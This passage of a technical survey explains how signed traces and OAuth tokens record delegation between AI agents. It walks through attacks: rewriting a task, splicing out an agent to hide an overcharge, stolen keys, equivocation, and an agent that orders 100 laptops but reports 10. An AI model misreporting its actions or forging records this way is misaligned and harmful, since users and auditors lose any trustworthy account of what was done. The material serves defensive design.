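Without the protocol, an agent sends the next one the user's task, a running list of results and the remaining work. Any agent can rewrite all of this before passing it on.

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a related system in which existing members vouch for a newcomer's key after checking the newcomer's identity outside the system, for example at a meeting. If agents signed their messages with such keys, receivers could spot impostors and altered messages. But the signatures wouldn't show which incoming message led to which outgoing one, so an auditor could not reliably reconstruct the path. The Verified Execution Trace adds this link between messages.

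### Ten fields and a signature

The agent at step i, written Aᵢ, creates a message with ten fields:

mᵢ = (ID, tsᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, Wᵢ, Rᵢ, P, H(mᵢ₋₁)).

It then signs the message's hash, σᵢ = Sign(H(mᵢ)). The message and its signature make one record. Here are the records for the laptop purchase, with invented details. This time A passes on the right number, and the 100 first appears at B.

| Field | Record 0 | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
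| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task identifier, ID | L-17 | L-17 | L-17 | L-17 |
| Time, tsᵢ | 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:03 | 9:04 |
| Step, i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deadline, D | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Sender, Aᵢ | U | A | B | C |
| Receiver, Aᵢ₊₁ | A | B | C | U |
| Completed work, Wᵢ | None | Chose a 14-inch model | Found a price of 590 euros at the shop | Ordered 100 laptops |
| Remaining work, Rᵢ | Buy 10 laptops at a good price | Find the best price for 10 of this model and buy them | Buy 100 of this model from the shop | None |
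| Allowed agents, P | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Hash of previous message | None | 5c02 | 7b1e | c4d8 |

U sets the task identifier, the deadline and the list of allowed agents, and every agent must copy them unchanged. This gives U some control over B and C, although U has no contract with the firms that run them. An agent that only forwards a task leaves the completed-work field empty. The last agent puts the final result in that field and addresses its record to U.

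Each agent adds its record to the trace and sends the whole trace on, so C receives records 0, 1 and 2 along with its task. An agent can see the path that led to it, but not what happens afterwards. U receives the full path with the result.

### Checks along the way and afterwards

The receiving agent checks the trace before it starts work and rejects the task if any check fails. After the task, an auditor can check the complete trace using only the trace and the public keys. U could run these checks itself or ask someone it trusts to run them.

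| What they check | Receiving agent, before it starts | Auditor, after the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | Those of the sender and the user, or every signature in the trace | Every signature |
| Hash links | None, or every link in the trace | Every link |
| The user's terms | Identifier, deadline and allowed agents in the newest record match the user's | They match in every record, and every agent is on the list |
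| Names and steps | The newest record names the right sender and receiver, both on the list, and has the right step number | The receiver named in each record is the sender of the next, and the steps run 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| Time | The deadline has not passed, and the newest timestamp is close to the current time | Timestamps never run backwards, apart from small clock errors, and every step met the deadline |
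| Repetition and completion | This agent has not accepted the same step of the same task before | The last record is addressed to the user and contains a result |

The receiving agent can use either of the methods in the first two rows. Under *sender verification*, it checks the signature of the agent that sent it the task and the user's signature on the original request. Under *full-trace verification*, it checks every signature and every hash link.

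Suppose B tries to hide its mistake by changing the 10 in record 1 to 100. A's signature no longer matches that record. With sender verification, C doesn't check A's signature, so it places the order, and only an audit of the trace would reveal the tampering. With full-trace verification, C finds that A's signature is invalid and refuses to place the order.

Full-trace verification takes more work as the path grows. With three agents in a row, the first checks one signature, the second two and the third three. That makes six checks in all, and with ten agents the total is 55. But signature checks take a tiny fraction of a second, while an ordinary task in the tests took about 45 seconds with one of the models, nearly all of it spent on calls to the model. Laws and colleagues therefore recommend full-trace verification as the default.

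U's own routine check covers much less. When the result arrives, U verifies C's signature, the identifier and the deadline, and confirms that C is on the allowed list. U learns about a problem earlier in the trace only if an agent rejected the task or if U asks for an audit.

### Where 10 becomes 100

The trace in the table passes all six of the auditor's checks. Nobody tampered with a record, every agent was on the list, and each handed the work to the agent it named. The auditor has to read the text to find that the order changed. In record 1, A asks B to buy 10 laptops, and in record 2, B asks C to buy 100. A's deployer can prove that A passed on the right number, and B's deployer can't credibly deny having signed the wrong one. The trace shows that the number changed at B's step, but not why.

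C could have noticed before placing the order, because its copy of the trace includes U's signed request for 10. But none of the receiving agent's checks compares the remaining work with that request. A program can easily compare the deadline because every agent has to copy it exactly, whereas the remaining work is supposed to change as agents complete parts of the task.

Now suppose that B passed on the right number and C ordered 100 by itself. C's order to the shop is not a message between agents, so the protocol doesn't record it, and the trace contains only C's report of the order. If C orders 100 and reports 10, every record shows 10, and U learns the real number from the invoice. The trace records the handovers and what each agent reported about its own work, so Laws and colleagues overstate its coverage when they describe it as a record of "every action taken in the system".

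### What the integrity theorem guarantees

Laws and colleagues prove a theorem about the traces that an auditor accepts. It rules out two kinds of false trace:

- a trace in which a message has an honest agent's valid signature, although that agent never signed the message;
- a trace in which an honest agent's message comes directly after a different message from the one whose hash the agent included.

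By the theorem, an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing either. "Negligible" here means that as keys and hashes get longer, the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of their length.

The proof shows that the attacker would have to break either the signature scheme or the hash function. Suppose a false trace of the first kind contains a request for 100 laptops that A never signed, with a signature that verifies as A's. Because a signature covers only the hash of a message, the attacker either forged the signature or copied it from a different message with the same hash that A did sign. A secure signature scheme prevents the forgery, even if the attacker could first get A to sign other messages of the attacker's choice. Copying the signature would require two messages with the same hash, which collision resistance makes infeasible.

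For the second kind, suppose someone replaces the request A received from U. A's message contains the hash of the real request, so the auditor accepts the replacement only if it has the same hash. The attacker would again need two different messages with the same hash.

The theorem also assumes a correct key registry, and it protects only messages signed by honest agents.

C's record contains the hash of message 2, which contains the hash of message 1, and so on back to U's request. If C is honest, a dishonest B can't later change any of these messages without causing a hash mismatch. A single honest agent late in the path therefore fixes the wording of everything before it. A dishonest agent can still rewrite any of its own records that come after the last honest agent's record.

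### How it differs from Ads.chain

In both designs, each signer names the next party. In Ads.chain, a record from anyone else fails the signature check. In the agent protocol, the receiving agent checks only the names in the newest record. Suppose A names B, but D, another agent on U's list, obtains the trace and signs record 2 in B's place. Under the checks as written, C would accept the task even if it verified the full trace. Only the auditor, who compares each record's signer with the agent named in the previous record, would find that A had chosen someone else. C should make the same comparison, which would take almost no extra work.

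Single custody matters less for agents than for ads. Pastor and colleagues require it because an ad space can be sold only once, whereas a task isn't used up when an agent passes it on, and a user may want two agents to try it. For a purchase, though, a copied task could mean two orders. Each agent keeps a list of the steps it has accepted so that it doesn't do the same step twice. B could still give the purchase to two different agents, a form of equivocation that an auditor can detect only by comparing the two agents' traces.

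Ads.chain allows gaps in the record where companies don't use it, but in the agent design, an agent that doesn't sign can't take part, because the next agent would reject its message. U also restricts participation to a list of allowed agents. This list resembles a publisher's ads.txt file, except that U signs it and attaches it to a single task. U therefore has to know in advance which agents might be useful, which is awkward in a system where agents are meant to find one another.

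The most important difference is that Ads.chain records hold labelled values, while the work fields in the agent protocol hold ordinary text. A program can compare a value such as "width = 300" with the ad space on the page. It can also confirm that nobody altered the sentence "Buy 100 of this model from the shop", but a person or an AI model has to judge whether that sentence is a fair version of the one in the previous record, which requires understanding both.

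Agents can put the most important values in fixed fields too. In an example from *PCM*, one agent asks another for a refund of 12,000 cents on order 81, and a person has approved refunds of up to 20,000 cents on that order. The receiver's software only has to compare the two amounts. With a similar limit of 10 laptops, C's software could have refused the order for 100.

This works only for values that somebody defined beforehand. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. A price limit would probably have prevented this, but the user only said "cheap", so one of the agents would have had to turn that word into a number.

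### When the chain becomes a graph

So far, each agent has passed its work to one other agent, but many systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic, for example, describes a research system in which a lead agent creates subagents that search for different things at the same time.

Suppose A asks two agents, B1 and B2, to get prices from different shops. Both send their answers to C, which buys from the cheaper shop. C's record has two predecessors, but the format has only one field for a previous hash. Putting the two answers in an artificial order wouldn't help, because B2 would have to include the hash of B1's message, which it never saw.

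The records instead form a *directed acyclic graph*. Each record points back to one or more earlier records, and following these pointers never leads back to the starting point. In Laws and colleagues' extension for such cases, a set of references replaces the step number. Each reference gives a predecessor's identity and the hash of its message, so C's record would contain

{(B1, H(m_B1)), (B2, H(m_B2))}.

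C can check either just the signatures of B1 and B2 or the signatures on all earlier records back to U's request. The auditor follows the references to rebuild the graph and checks every signature and hash.

Laws and colleagues describe this extension in one paragraph and prove their theorem only for a chain. The proof should carry over, because each reference still contains a hash. Losing the step numbers is a bigger problem, because in a chain they let an auditor catch a dishonest agent that signs two different messages for the same step. In a graph, A has a good reason to sign two messages after receiving one request, so the auditor needs another way to tell permitted branches from forbidden ones. Liu and Yu suggest a signed limit on the number of branches from each record and a verifier that counts them.

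Some branches also end without a result for legitimate reasons. PANDA can give the same subtask to several agents, accept the first successful answer and cancel the rest. An auditor who expected every branch to reach the user would raise false alarms.

Nennemann (2026), in *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows*, proposes a concrete format for such graphs. Each record has a unique identifier, a label for the action, such as "process_payment", and a list of its parents' identifiers. The list is empty if the record starts a workflow. The receiver checks that:

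- it has a record for every parent;
- no parent has a later timestamp than the new record, with a recommended tolerance of 30 seconds;
- the parents' own references never lead back to the new record.

The hashes in Laws and colleagues' version make the last check unnecessary, because nobody can include the hash of a message that doesn't exist yet. Unlike identifiers, hashes also fix the contents of the parent record. If B1's deployer signed a second record with the same identifier but a different price, C's reference to that identifier would match both versions. Nennemann requires receivers to reject an identifier they have recently seen, but an auditor who receives only the second version can't tell that the identifier was reused. An append-only store of all records would solve this, but Nennemann's proposal makes it optional. Nennemann submitted the draft as an individual to the IETF, an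 internet standards body, and it expired in August 2026 after one version.

A graph also makes it easier to leave out a predecessor. Suppose B1 offers the laptops at 590 euros and B2 offers them at 640. C buys at 640 and cites only B2. Every signature and hash in C's record still verifies. If A sent separate messages to B1 and B2, an auditor who follows the references back from C's record will reach B2, A and U, but not B1's lower offer. Nennemann acknowledges that no mechanism can force an agent to list everything that influenced its output.

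## Can the tokens that grant permission also record the path?

Many services already require a signed document before they let an agent act. Before C can order laptops, for example, the shop requires evidence that C may buy on U's behalf. This is often an *access token*, a short-lived string that an authorization server issues and usually signs. If these tokens also listed the agents on the path, companies might not need a separate record system.

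A token records permission, though, while the signed traces described so far record actions. Suppose C's token lets it buy laptops for U until noon. The token looks the same whether C orders 10 laptops, 100 or none. Conversely, C's signed report of an order for 100 doesn't show that anybody allowed the order. An auditor needs both records to tell an unauthorised purchase from an authorised mistake.

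### How a token names earlier agents

Many access tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) covers the case where a service that has received a token needs to call another service. The first service sends its token to the authorization server and gets back a new one for the next call. The IETF approved the specification in 2020 as RFC 8693.

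The request can contain two tokens. The *subject token* identifies the party on whose behalf the work happens, here U. The optional *actor token* identifies the party that will do the work. When B prepares to call C, the new token might contain

{subject: U, actor: {B, actor: {A}}}.

The outermost actor, B, is the current one, and each actor nested inside it acted earlier. The specification calls this field the *act claim*.

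The result resembles a chain of records, but the server signs the whole token and the agents sign none of it. The list therefore shows the path only as the server recorded it. The list is also missing when the server receives no actor token, because the server can then issue only an impersonation token, which names U but not the agent using it.

RFC 8693 also requires a service deciding whether to grant access to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the list are "informational only". C may refuse a request because B sent it, but not because A appears further back. An exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If U cancels the old token, for example, the new one may remain valid.

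### Two genuine paths, one false token

In February 2026 Chiradeep Chhaya reported a problem with these lists to the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) describes how an attacker can combine valid tokens from different tasks to obtain a signed token for a delegation that never took place. Action records can be spliced too, but in this attack the honest server joins the pieces.

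This happens because the server checks the subject token and the actor token separately. It verifies that each is genuine, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to verify that they belong to the same task.

One of Chhaya's examples is a hospital where doctors use AI agents:

| Path | Doctor | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | Patel, oncology | Clinical notes | Lab results |
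| Genuine | Kim, radiology | Imaging | Report generator |
| Spliced | Patel, oncology | Clinical notes | Report generator |

An attacker who controls the clinical notes agent can produce the spliced path in four steps.

1. The attacker takes the notes agent's token, which names Patel as the subject and the notes agent as the current actor.
2. The attacker obtains a credential that identifies the report generator. It might be in a log on shared machines. If the attacker also controls the report generator, that agent can simply log in and hand over its own credential.
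3. The attacker sends both to the server, which finds both signatures valid.
4. The server signs a new token with Patel as the subject, the report generator as the current actor and the notes agent as the earlier actor.

The hospital built the report generator for radiology images, but a records system that accepts this token might open Patel's oncology files to it.

How much of the token's record is false depends on where the attacker got the credential. If the attacker controls both agents, the notes agent did pass on the work, and only the hospital's approval is missing. If the attacker copied the credential from a log, the report generator took no part, and an auditor who trusted the token would blame its deployer for something the notes agent did.

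Chhaya shows from the text of RFC 8693 that the specification permits such tokens, but reports no attack on a running server and does not show how many products would issue them.

### Replies from the working group

Chhaya anticipated the objection that a false history does no harm if services treat earlier actors as informational, and answered that auditors rely on whatever a log contains. The hospital example supports a stronger answer, because the false entry there is the current actor, which RFC 8693 lets services use to decide on access.

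RFC 8693 already defines an optional field, *may_act*, that names who may act for the subject. If Patel's token had named only the lab results agent, the server could have refused the exchange. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about AI agents that act for users, agreed there was a gap but doubted that such lists would be practical. The list of allowed agents in the Verified Execution Trace has the same drawback, because agents often learn which helpers they need only while working.

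Dissanayaka suggested that an agent ask the server for permission each time it finds a helper. The server would check its own policy or ask the user, and then issue a token addressed to that helper. At the next exchange, the actor would have to be the helper named as the token's addressee.

Chiradeep Chhaya supported this on the list (2026) but warned that the matching rule alone would only move the splice one step earlier. The attacker could first ask for a token addressed to the report generator and then exchange it without a mismatch. The server therefore also has to check whether the notes agent may delegate to the report generator for Patel. Every hop then has to wait for the server, and a server failure would stop all delegation between agents.

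Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more sceptical, arguing that each server must weigh the risk of accepting an exchange because nobody can predict an agent's route and no single rule would suit every case. A compulsory list of actors would also reveal past dealings between companies. Lombardo added that the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, which Chhaya had cited as a real-world precedent, had different causes. The service accepted actor tokens inside an unsigned wrapper and did not check which customer they belonged to.

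Chhaya conceded the point about Microsoft and agreed that a repair belonged in a separate document, but still asked that the specifications name these attacks so that developers know to consider them. That seems reasonable even if Lombardo is right about the rest, because developers can't weigh the risk of an attack they have never heard of.

### Signatures from the agents, and paths with names left out

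*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, is the most detailed fix. It defines six profiles that combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure.

In a *declared* profile, the server vouches for the path and the agents sign nothing. This protects the list only if no agent colludes with the server that issues its tokens. In a *verified* profile, each agent also signs a *step proof* before the server issues the next token. For an agent N, the proof is roughly

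Sign_N(workflow identifier, previous state, subject, path visible to N, next recipient, time).

The previous state is a hash that depends on all the steps accepted so far, like the previous-hash field in a chain of action records. The server must check that N was an intended recipient of the old token and that the proof was made with a key the server trusts for N. In the hospital, an attacker who copied a login credential from a log would now also need the report generator's signing key.

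The level of disclosure determines which agents a recipient can see in the token. The draft gives an example of each:

- *Full disclosure* shows the whole path. Before an emergency change to critical infrastructure, each system may need to see that the engineer, the incident commander and the security approver all took part.
- *Subset disclosure* lets the server choose which agents each recipient sees. In the review of a large acquisition, the lawyers may not be allowed to know who else contributed, while the chief executive sees more of the path.
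- *Actor-only disclosure* shows just the current actor. In a bank's payment system, the fraud-scoring service needs to know only that the sanctions-screening service called it.

These options answer Lombardo's worry about revealing past dealings, but they weaken the evidence. Suppose the server hides A from C. When C later calls the shop, it signs a visible path of B and C and a hash it cannot interpret, so C has not vouched for anything before B. An auditor who wants to know who came first needs B's step proof, and Prasad and colleagues rely largely on the servers to keep such proofs. If B's deployer and the server collude, C's signature doesn't reveal what they hid.

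Even a fully disclosed path doesn't record the work the agents did. The draft explicitly excludes the integrity of the content that agents send one another, so the chain from A to C would look the same whether B asked for 10 laptops or 100. An agent also joins the path only when it calls another party. One that does its part alone and returns a result doesn't appear, although it can sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted the task. In a related draft on the IETF's site, each visible agent similarly signs its own participation and the target it authorised.

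### A record of what each agent allowed

Naming the agents doesn't show what each one permitted the next to do. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the act claim and adds a list with one record for each handover. Each record gives the delegating agent, the receiving agent, the time and the permissions granted. These permissions can shrink from one hop to the next but never grow.

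The permissions can include rules that software can enforce. In the draft's example, an agent may check the stock of item 123 and do nothing else. A limit of 10 laptops could go in the same field. The server can also pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for instance when an agent uses a particular helper for the first time.

The authorization server signs every record, but the delegating agent's signature is optional. Liu and colleagues' claim that neither the server nor an agent can construct or deny a record alone is true only if the agent signs. Without that signature, B's deployer can say that the server invented the handover to C, and U must again trust the server's account. The draft also covers only linear paths, so it cannot represent a purchase in which C combines offers from two agents.

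### Tokens that agents extend themselves

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets agents delegate without contacting a server at every hop. It uses a token format called Biscuit. The person or system that starts the task signs the token's first block, which sets the limits. Each agent that delegates then appends a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, states a reason and narrows the permissions. In the paper's example, an orchestrator with a budget of $5 gives a research agent 50 cents, and the research agent gives a temporary helper 10 cents. If the helper tried to raise its own limit, the token would fail verification.

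The agent that finishes the work can append a *completion block* with the cost and a hash of the result, so the token records action as well as permission. But the block is optional, and it contains the agent's own report, which Prakash acknowledges could be false. The delegating agent or an outside party can confirm the result with a second signature, but the protocol doesn't require one.

The token's budget also limits only individual orders, because the token doesn't keep a running total. If C's token allows 5,900 euros, enough for 10 laptops at 590 euros each, C could place that order ten times, and U would receive 100 laptops unless some other system added up the spending.

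The orchestrator generates each temporary helper's private key, so it could have made any signature that appears to come from that helper.

Prakash tested 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds, and the protocol rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four kinds but not the other two, delegating more times than allowed and leaving the reason blank. The blank-reason test shows only that an agent has to write something. None of the attacks involved a false completion block or agents working together. The protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task of about 2.7 seconds, averaged over ten runs on one machine, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

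In *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a Human Delegation Provenance token identifies the human who authorised the task, describes the task in ordinary language and ties it to one session. Each agent then adds a summary of what it intends to do, with a signature that covers everything before it.

In the current version, however, all the signatures use one key, which belongs to the *issuer*, the system that created the token. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded a hop, not that the named agent produced it. Such a signature wouldn't settle a dispute between the deployers of B and C. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

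### A receipt signed by the user

U's own request could also be disputed. A's deployer might say that U approved 100 laptops, and U might have only a chat message to show otherwise. In Nelson's (2026) *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, the user signs a receipt before the agent starts. This receipt is much like the mandates that payment companies are developing for purchases by agents.

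The deployer first shows U the instructions that it plans to give the agent. U then signs a statement with four main parts:

- the operations that the agent may perform;
- prohibitions that the deployer cannot override;
- the period in which the permission is valid;
- a hash of the deployer's instructions.

The receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent gets control, so neither U nor the deployer can quietly replace it later. If the deployer changes its instructions, their hash will no longer match the one in the receipt.

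But someone has to see the new instructions to compute that hash. The public log contains only what U approved, although Nelson writes that any deviation is provable from it. A dishonest deployer could run A on different instructions and show the auditor the approved text. An optional measurement by secure hardware could make this harder by tying the receipt to the model and instructions actually in use.

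A receipt also doesn't show what the agent did with its permission. Sub-receipts can extend a receipt to further agents, but the orchestrator signs them in place of the user. For those hops, the user again depends on the orchestrator to sign only what the user would have approved.

### Five proposals, no standard

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires within six months unless a newer version replaces it. The drafts below are individual proposals, not standards, and no newer versions are known.

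| Proposal | What a verifier needs | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prasad and colleagues | The server's public key; for an audit of a verified profile, also the stored step proofs and the agents' public keys | Individual draft, version 01 of 15 June; expires on 17 December |
| Liu and colleagues | The server's public key, and the agents' public keys where they signed | Individual draft, version 00 of 6 June; expires on 8 December |
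| Prakash | Public keys from the companies' websites or from the agents' identifiers | Preprint from March, with code in Python and Rust |
| Dalugoda | The issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time | Paper with code, and an individual draft, version 00, that was active in March |
| Nelson | The user's public key and proof that the receipt is in the log | Individual draft from June, for information only; expires on 15 December |

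In April, Prasad and colleagues addressed the draft with six profiles to an IETF group called SPICE, and in May they submitted it to the OAuth group as a new draft.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* is much closer to becoming a standard. The OAuth working group adopted it, and the IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May. It lets companies that run separate authorization servers pass a user's identity and permissions between them. It would help C's deployer obtain a token that the shop accepts, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't define a signed record of the hops that led there.

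## Can a dishonest intermediary alter, cut or forge the chain?

In another version of the laptop purchase, every agent passes on the right number. B finds the laptops for 590 euros each and hands the purchase to C, but C buys them for 640 euros each from a different shop, which pays C's deployer a commission. In an honest trace, U would see B's price of 590 euros right before C's 640. C's deployer would rather show U a shorter path, from U to A to C, in which C did the price search itself and found nothing cheaper.

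This is a *splice* of action records instead of access tokens. C already has the records it needs, because the whole trace travels with the task. If the splice succeeds, U loses the evidence of the overcharge and has no reason to question B's deployer, the only witness to the lower price.

### Five designs against one splice

With an *unsigned list* of steps, C can delete B's entry and send U the rest, or change the 10 in A's entry to 100. Adding hashes without signatures doesn't help, since C can recompute them.

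Suppose instead that each party *signs its own entry* but includes nothing about the other entries. C can no longer change A's entry, but it can still leave out B's, because the signatures of U, A and C all verify without it.

Signed records with a *hash link* do better, but only once an honest party has added a record after B's. Say A's record has the hash 2ae0 and B's has f193. If C were honest and passed the task to another agent, D, C's record would contain f193, and D couldn't remove only B's record without causing a mismatch. But in the laptop purchase, C itself writes the record that should contain f193. To leave out B's record, C can insert 2ae0 instead, number its own step 2 rather than 3, and sign the result. All the signatures verify and all the hashes match. The integrity theorem that Laws and colleagues proved doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the links that honest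 agents make.

Adding a *named successor* exposes the splice. A's record names B as the receiver, so the next record must come from B, and C can't replace B's name with its own without invalidating A's signature. A verifier in Ads.chain or an auditor of a Verified Execution Trace would find the mismatch.

U could still miss it. C is the last agent, so no other agent examines the trace after C signs, and U's routine check doesn't compare the names. U's software should compare them rather than leave this to an audit that may never happen.

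With *co-signed hops*, C's record needs a second signature from the party that delegated the work. C claims that A delegated it, but A never gave C the task and, if honest, won't sign. The verifier therefore rejects C's record.

### 27,000 edited chains

Liu and Yu compared three ways of linking signed records, none of which names a successor. Their signed linked list is the hash-linked design that C has just defeated. Each record contains the hash of its parent, the record it follows.

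The *Merkle variant* replaces that hash with one value computed from the whole path so far. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. In a path of eight records, a deployer could prove that one record belongs to the path by supplying three other hashes instead of the seven other records. This helps an auditor checking a single step, but an auditor looking for gaps still needs every record.

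In the *co-signed graph*, the deployers of A and B both sign the same text for the hop between them:

τ = (label, H(v_A), v̄_B).

Here v_A is A's record, and v̄_B is B's record with these two signatures left blank. The label stops anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol. Because v̄_B includes the hash of B's output, an expiry time and a random number, A approves only that specific record from B. B's deployer then signs the completed record. A hop between two agents of the same deployer needs only that deployer's signature.

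Liu and Yu considered five kinds of structural edit. An unsigned list, with or without hashes, stops none of them.

| Edit | Example | Records signed separately | Records signed and linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a record that has no genuine place in the path | An agent appears that never received the task | Rejected | Rejected |
| Remove a middle record and join the ends | B disappears from between A and C | Accepted | Rejected |
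| Move a record into another chain | B's price from last month's purchase appears in this one | Rejected | Rejected |
| Revise a record after others have built on it | The 10 in A's record becomes 100 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Add further successors to a valid record | A's record gains a third successor when A allowed two | Accepted | Rejected, if the record includes a signed limit and the verifier keeps count |

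The entry for moving a separately signed record looks too favourable. B's record from last month still has a valid signature, so a verifier would notice the move only if the signed part identified the purchase.

Liu and Yu then used software to make 27,000 edited chains. It tried each edit 1,000 times on each of the three linked designs, for 15,000 tests of the link checks. It then repeated the first four edits against the complete verifier, for another 12,000 tests. The verifier accepted none of them.

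This tested whether the verifiers were coded correctly. The edits were not a serious attempt to forge a signature or find a hash collision, and if neither is feasible, a correct verifier must reject every edit on the list. An accepted chain would have meant that a check was missing or wrong. The test found no such mistake, which is useful to know, but all three designs scored the same, so the result gives no reason to choose one over another.

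The edits also came from a fixed list. In an earlier campaign, language models devised their own attacks, mostly against the linked list. Liu and Yu treat those results only as background because they haven't repeated the campaign since revising the co-signature format.

Each record also includes the length of the path up to that point, and the verifier rejects a chain if the number of records doesn't match. Liu and Yu list this as their defence against truncation. The check detects records missing from the beginning or middle, but not from the end, because the length in the new last record matches the shortened chain.

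### A thief with C's key

The table's claim that a hash link stops somebody from removing B assumes a forger who can't sign for C and so has to keep C's record as it is, with the hash of B's record inside. C's own deployer holds C's key, so it can sign a record without that hash, which is how C was able to remove B.

Liu and Yu analyse this case as key theft. Their results also apply to a dishonest deployer of C, because the deployer can make the same records as a thief who has C's key.

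| Keys the attacker holds | Aim | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C's | Attach C's record to a parent that never chose C | Succeeds | Fails |
| A's | Change A's record after B has linked to it | Fails | Fails |
| The key of a deployer that runs the last few agents | Rewrite all of those agents' records | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A's and C's | Invent a hop from A to C | Succeeds | Succeeds |

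The first row is the paper's central result. In the linked list, the thief hashes A's record and signs, and in the Merkle variant, the thief recomputes the value for the whole path and signs. The attack always works on both designs because neither requires A to do anything. In the co-signed graph, the thief would need A's signature on a text that A never signed, and the chance of forging one is negligible.

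The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the design. The verifier requires A's signature, and a forger can't produce it without A's key. Liu and Yu also tested this in a small working system, in which one agent found another, delegated a task to it and received text written by a language model. They made one kind of false claim using only the child's key, which passed verification with the linked list but failed with the co-signed graph.

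A linked list with a named successor would also have rejected that claim, if the parent had named someone else. But if A did choose C, somebody who steals C's key a month later can write a new record to follow A's old one, perhaps with a lower price, whereas co-signatures would require the thief to get A's signature on the new record too.

Co-signing takes little computing time. On three Amazon servers in separate zones, creating a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and the complete check took 5.0 milliseconds. In the working system, a task took 771 milliseconds without records, 813 with co-signatures and 826 with the simpler linked list. The linked list needs less computation than co-signing, so its slower result must be due to ordinary variation, probably in the model's speed.

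The larger drawback is that A's deployer has to be online to sign B's record. The text it signs includes the hash of B's output, so B has already done its work by then. If A's deployer refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. A dishonest A could use this veto to avoid any record of having hired B. In the Verified Execution Trace, by contrast, A signs as it hands over the task and can then go offline.

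Liu and Yu suggest using the linked list for hops within one company and co-signatures between companies. That seems sensible, although several co-signed hops in a row need several companies' signing services to be available.

### When A helps C

Suppose C's deployer offers A's deployer a share of the commission. A has already signed record 1, which names B as its successor. A then signs a second version that names C instead, and C attaches its record to this version. The path from U to A to C has valid signatures and matching hashes, and the successor named in record 1 is the agent that follows. If the design requires a co-signature, A supplies that as well.

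None of the five designs prevents this. Liu and Yu exclude collusion between the two ends of a hop from their model, and the last row of their key analysis shows why. A co-signature proves that A and C both agreed to the record, but not that A gave C the task at the time or that B wasn't involved.

The only evidence against the forgery is B's copy of the original record 1, which A signed and which names B. An auditor who compares this copy with the version in U's trace will see that A signed two conflicting records for one step, which is called *equivocation*. In a graph, where an agent may have more than one successor, the two records are evidence against A only if U limited A to one successor in advance.

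B's copy doesn't prove that C took part in the fraud. B's own record 2 names C, but it shows only that B signed a handover. C's deployer can claim it never received record 2 and knew only of A's request. To refute this, B would need something C had signed, such as a receipt for the task.

### One signature per step

Laws and colleagues prove that equivocation is enough to convict the signer. Their argument starts with *replay*, which means resending a genuine message, for example to make C place a second order. Signatures and hashes can't expose a replay, because the message is unchanged.

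To prevent this, each agent in the Verified Execution Trace keeps a list of the steps it has accepted. It can delete an entry after the deadline, because the deadline check will reject a late copy. An honest agent therefore carries out each step at most once and signs at most one message for it.

The theorem follows from this rule. Suppose an auditor holds two different messages with the same task, step and sender, and both signatures verify. An honest sender would have signed at most one of them. As in the integrity theorem, nobody else could feasibly have forged the other signature, so the sender broke the rule.

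Each of Liu and Yu's records contains a random number for the same purpose. A verifier that stores these numbers can reject a record the second time it appears. But another company's verifier doesn't have that store, so C's deployer could present the same record to both verifiers.

The theorem helps only if the auditor gets both messages. Laws and colleagues have the auditor ask every agent on U's allowed list for its copies, and honest agents comply. In the laptop purchase, B would hand over the original record 1, and A's deployer would have no defence. But the auditor might not think to ask, because the laptops arrive, the trace passes every check, and 640 euros isn't an absurd price. Unless U's auditor collects copies after every task, the forgery will probably be discovered only if B's deployer complains, perhaps about not being paid.

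The protocol also assumes that dishonest agents don't collude. The auditor relies on this assumption to find both of A's conflicting messages, though once found, the two signatures are enough to convict A no matter who else was involved. Laws and colleagues argue that a hidden branch can't affect the result if it never reaches an honest party. But if B's deployer joins the scheme, B's work can shape the result while no honest party holds a record of it. The auditor can then get the same false path from all three agents.

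The rule could also classify an honest agent as malicious. Suppose B's server crashes and A gives the task to C instead. A has now signed two messages for step 1, so it meets the theorem's definition of malicious. The protocol doesn't describe a way to withdraw a delegation, which agents would need in practice.

The experiments by Laws and colleagues cover simpler forgeries. In a system without signatures, when the user's task reached a dishonest agent that rewrote it, every result that would otherwise have been correct was ruined. Tampering with the list of completed work succeeded in 43% of such cases with one model and 56% with another. Full-trace verification caught all of these attacks while the task was still running. None of the thirteen kinds of attack tested involved a replay, two conflicting records or two dishonest agents, so protection against those depends on the proofs and their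 assumptions.

### Programs that travelled

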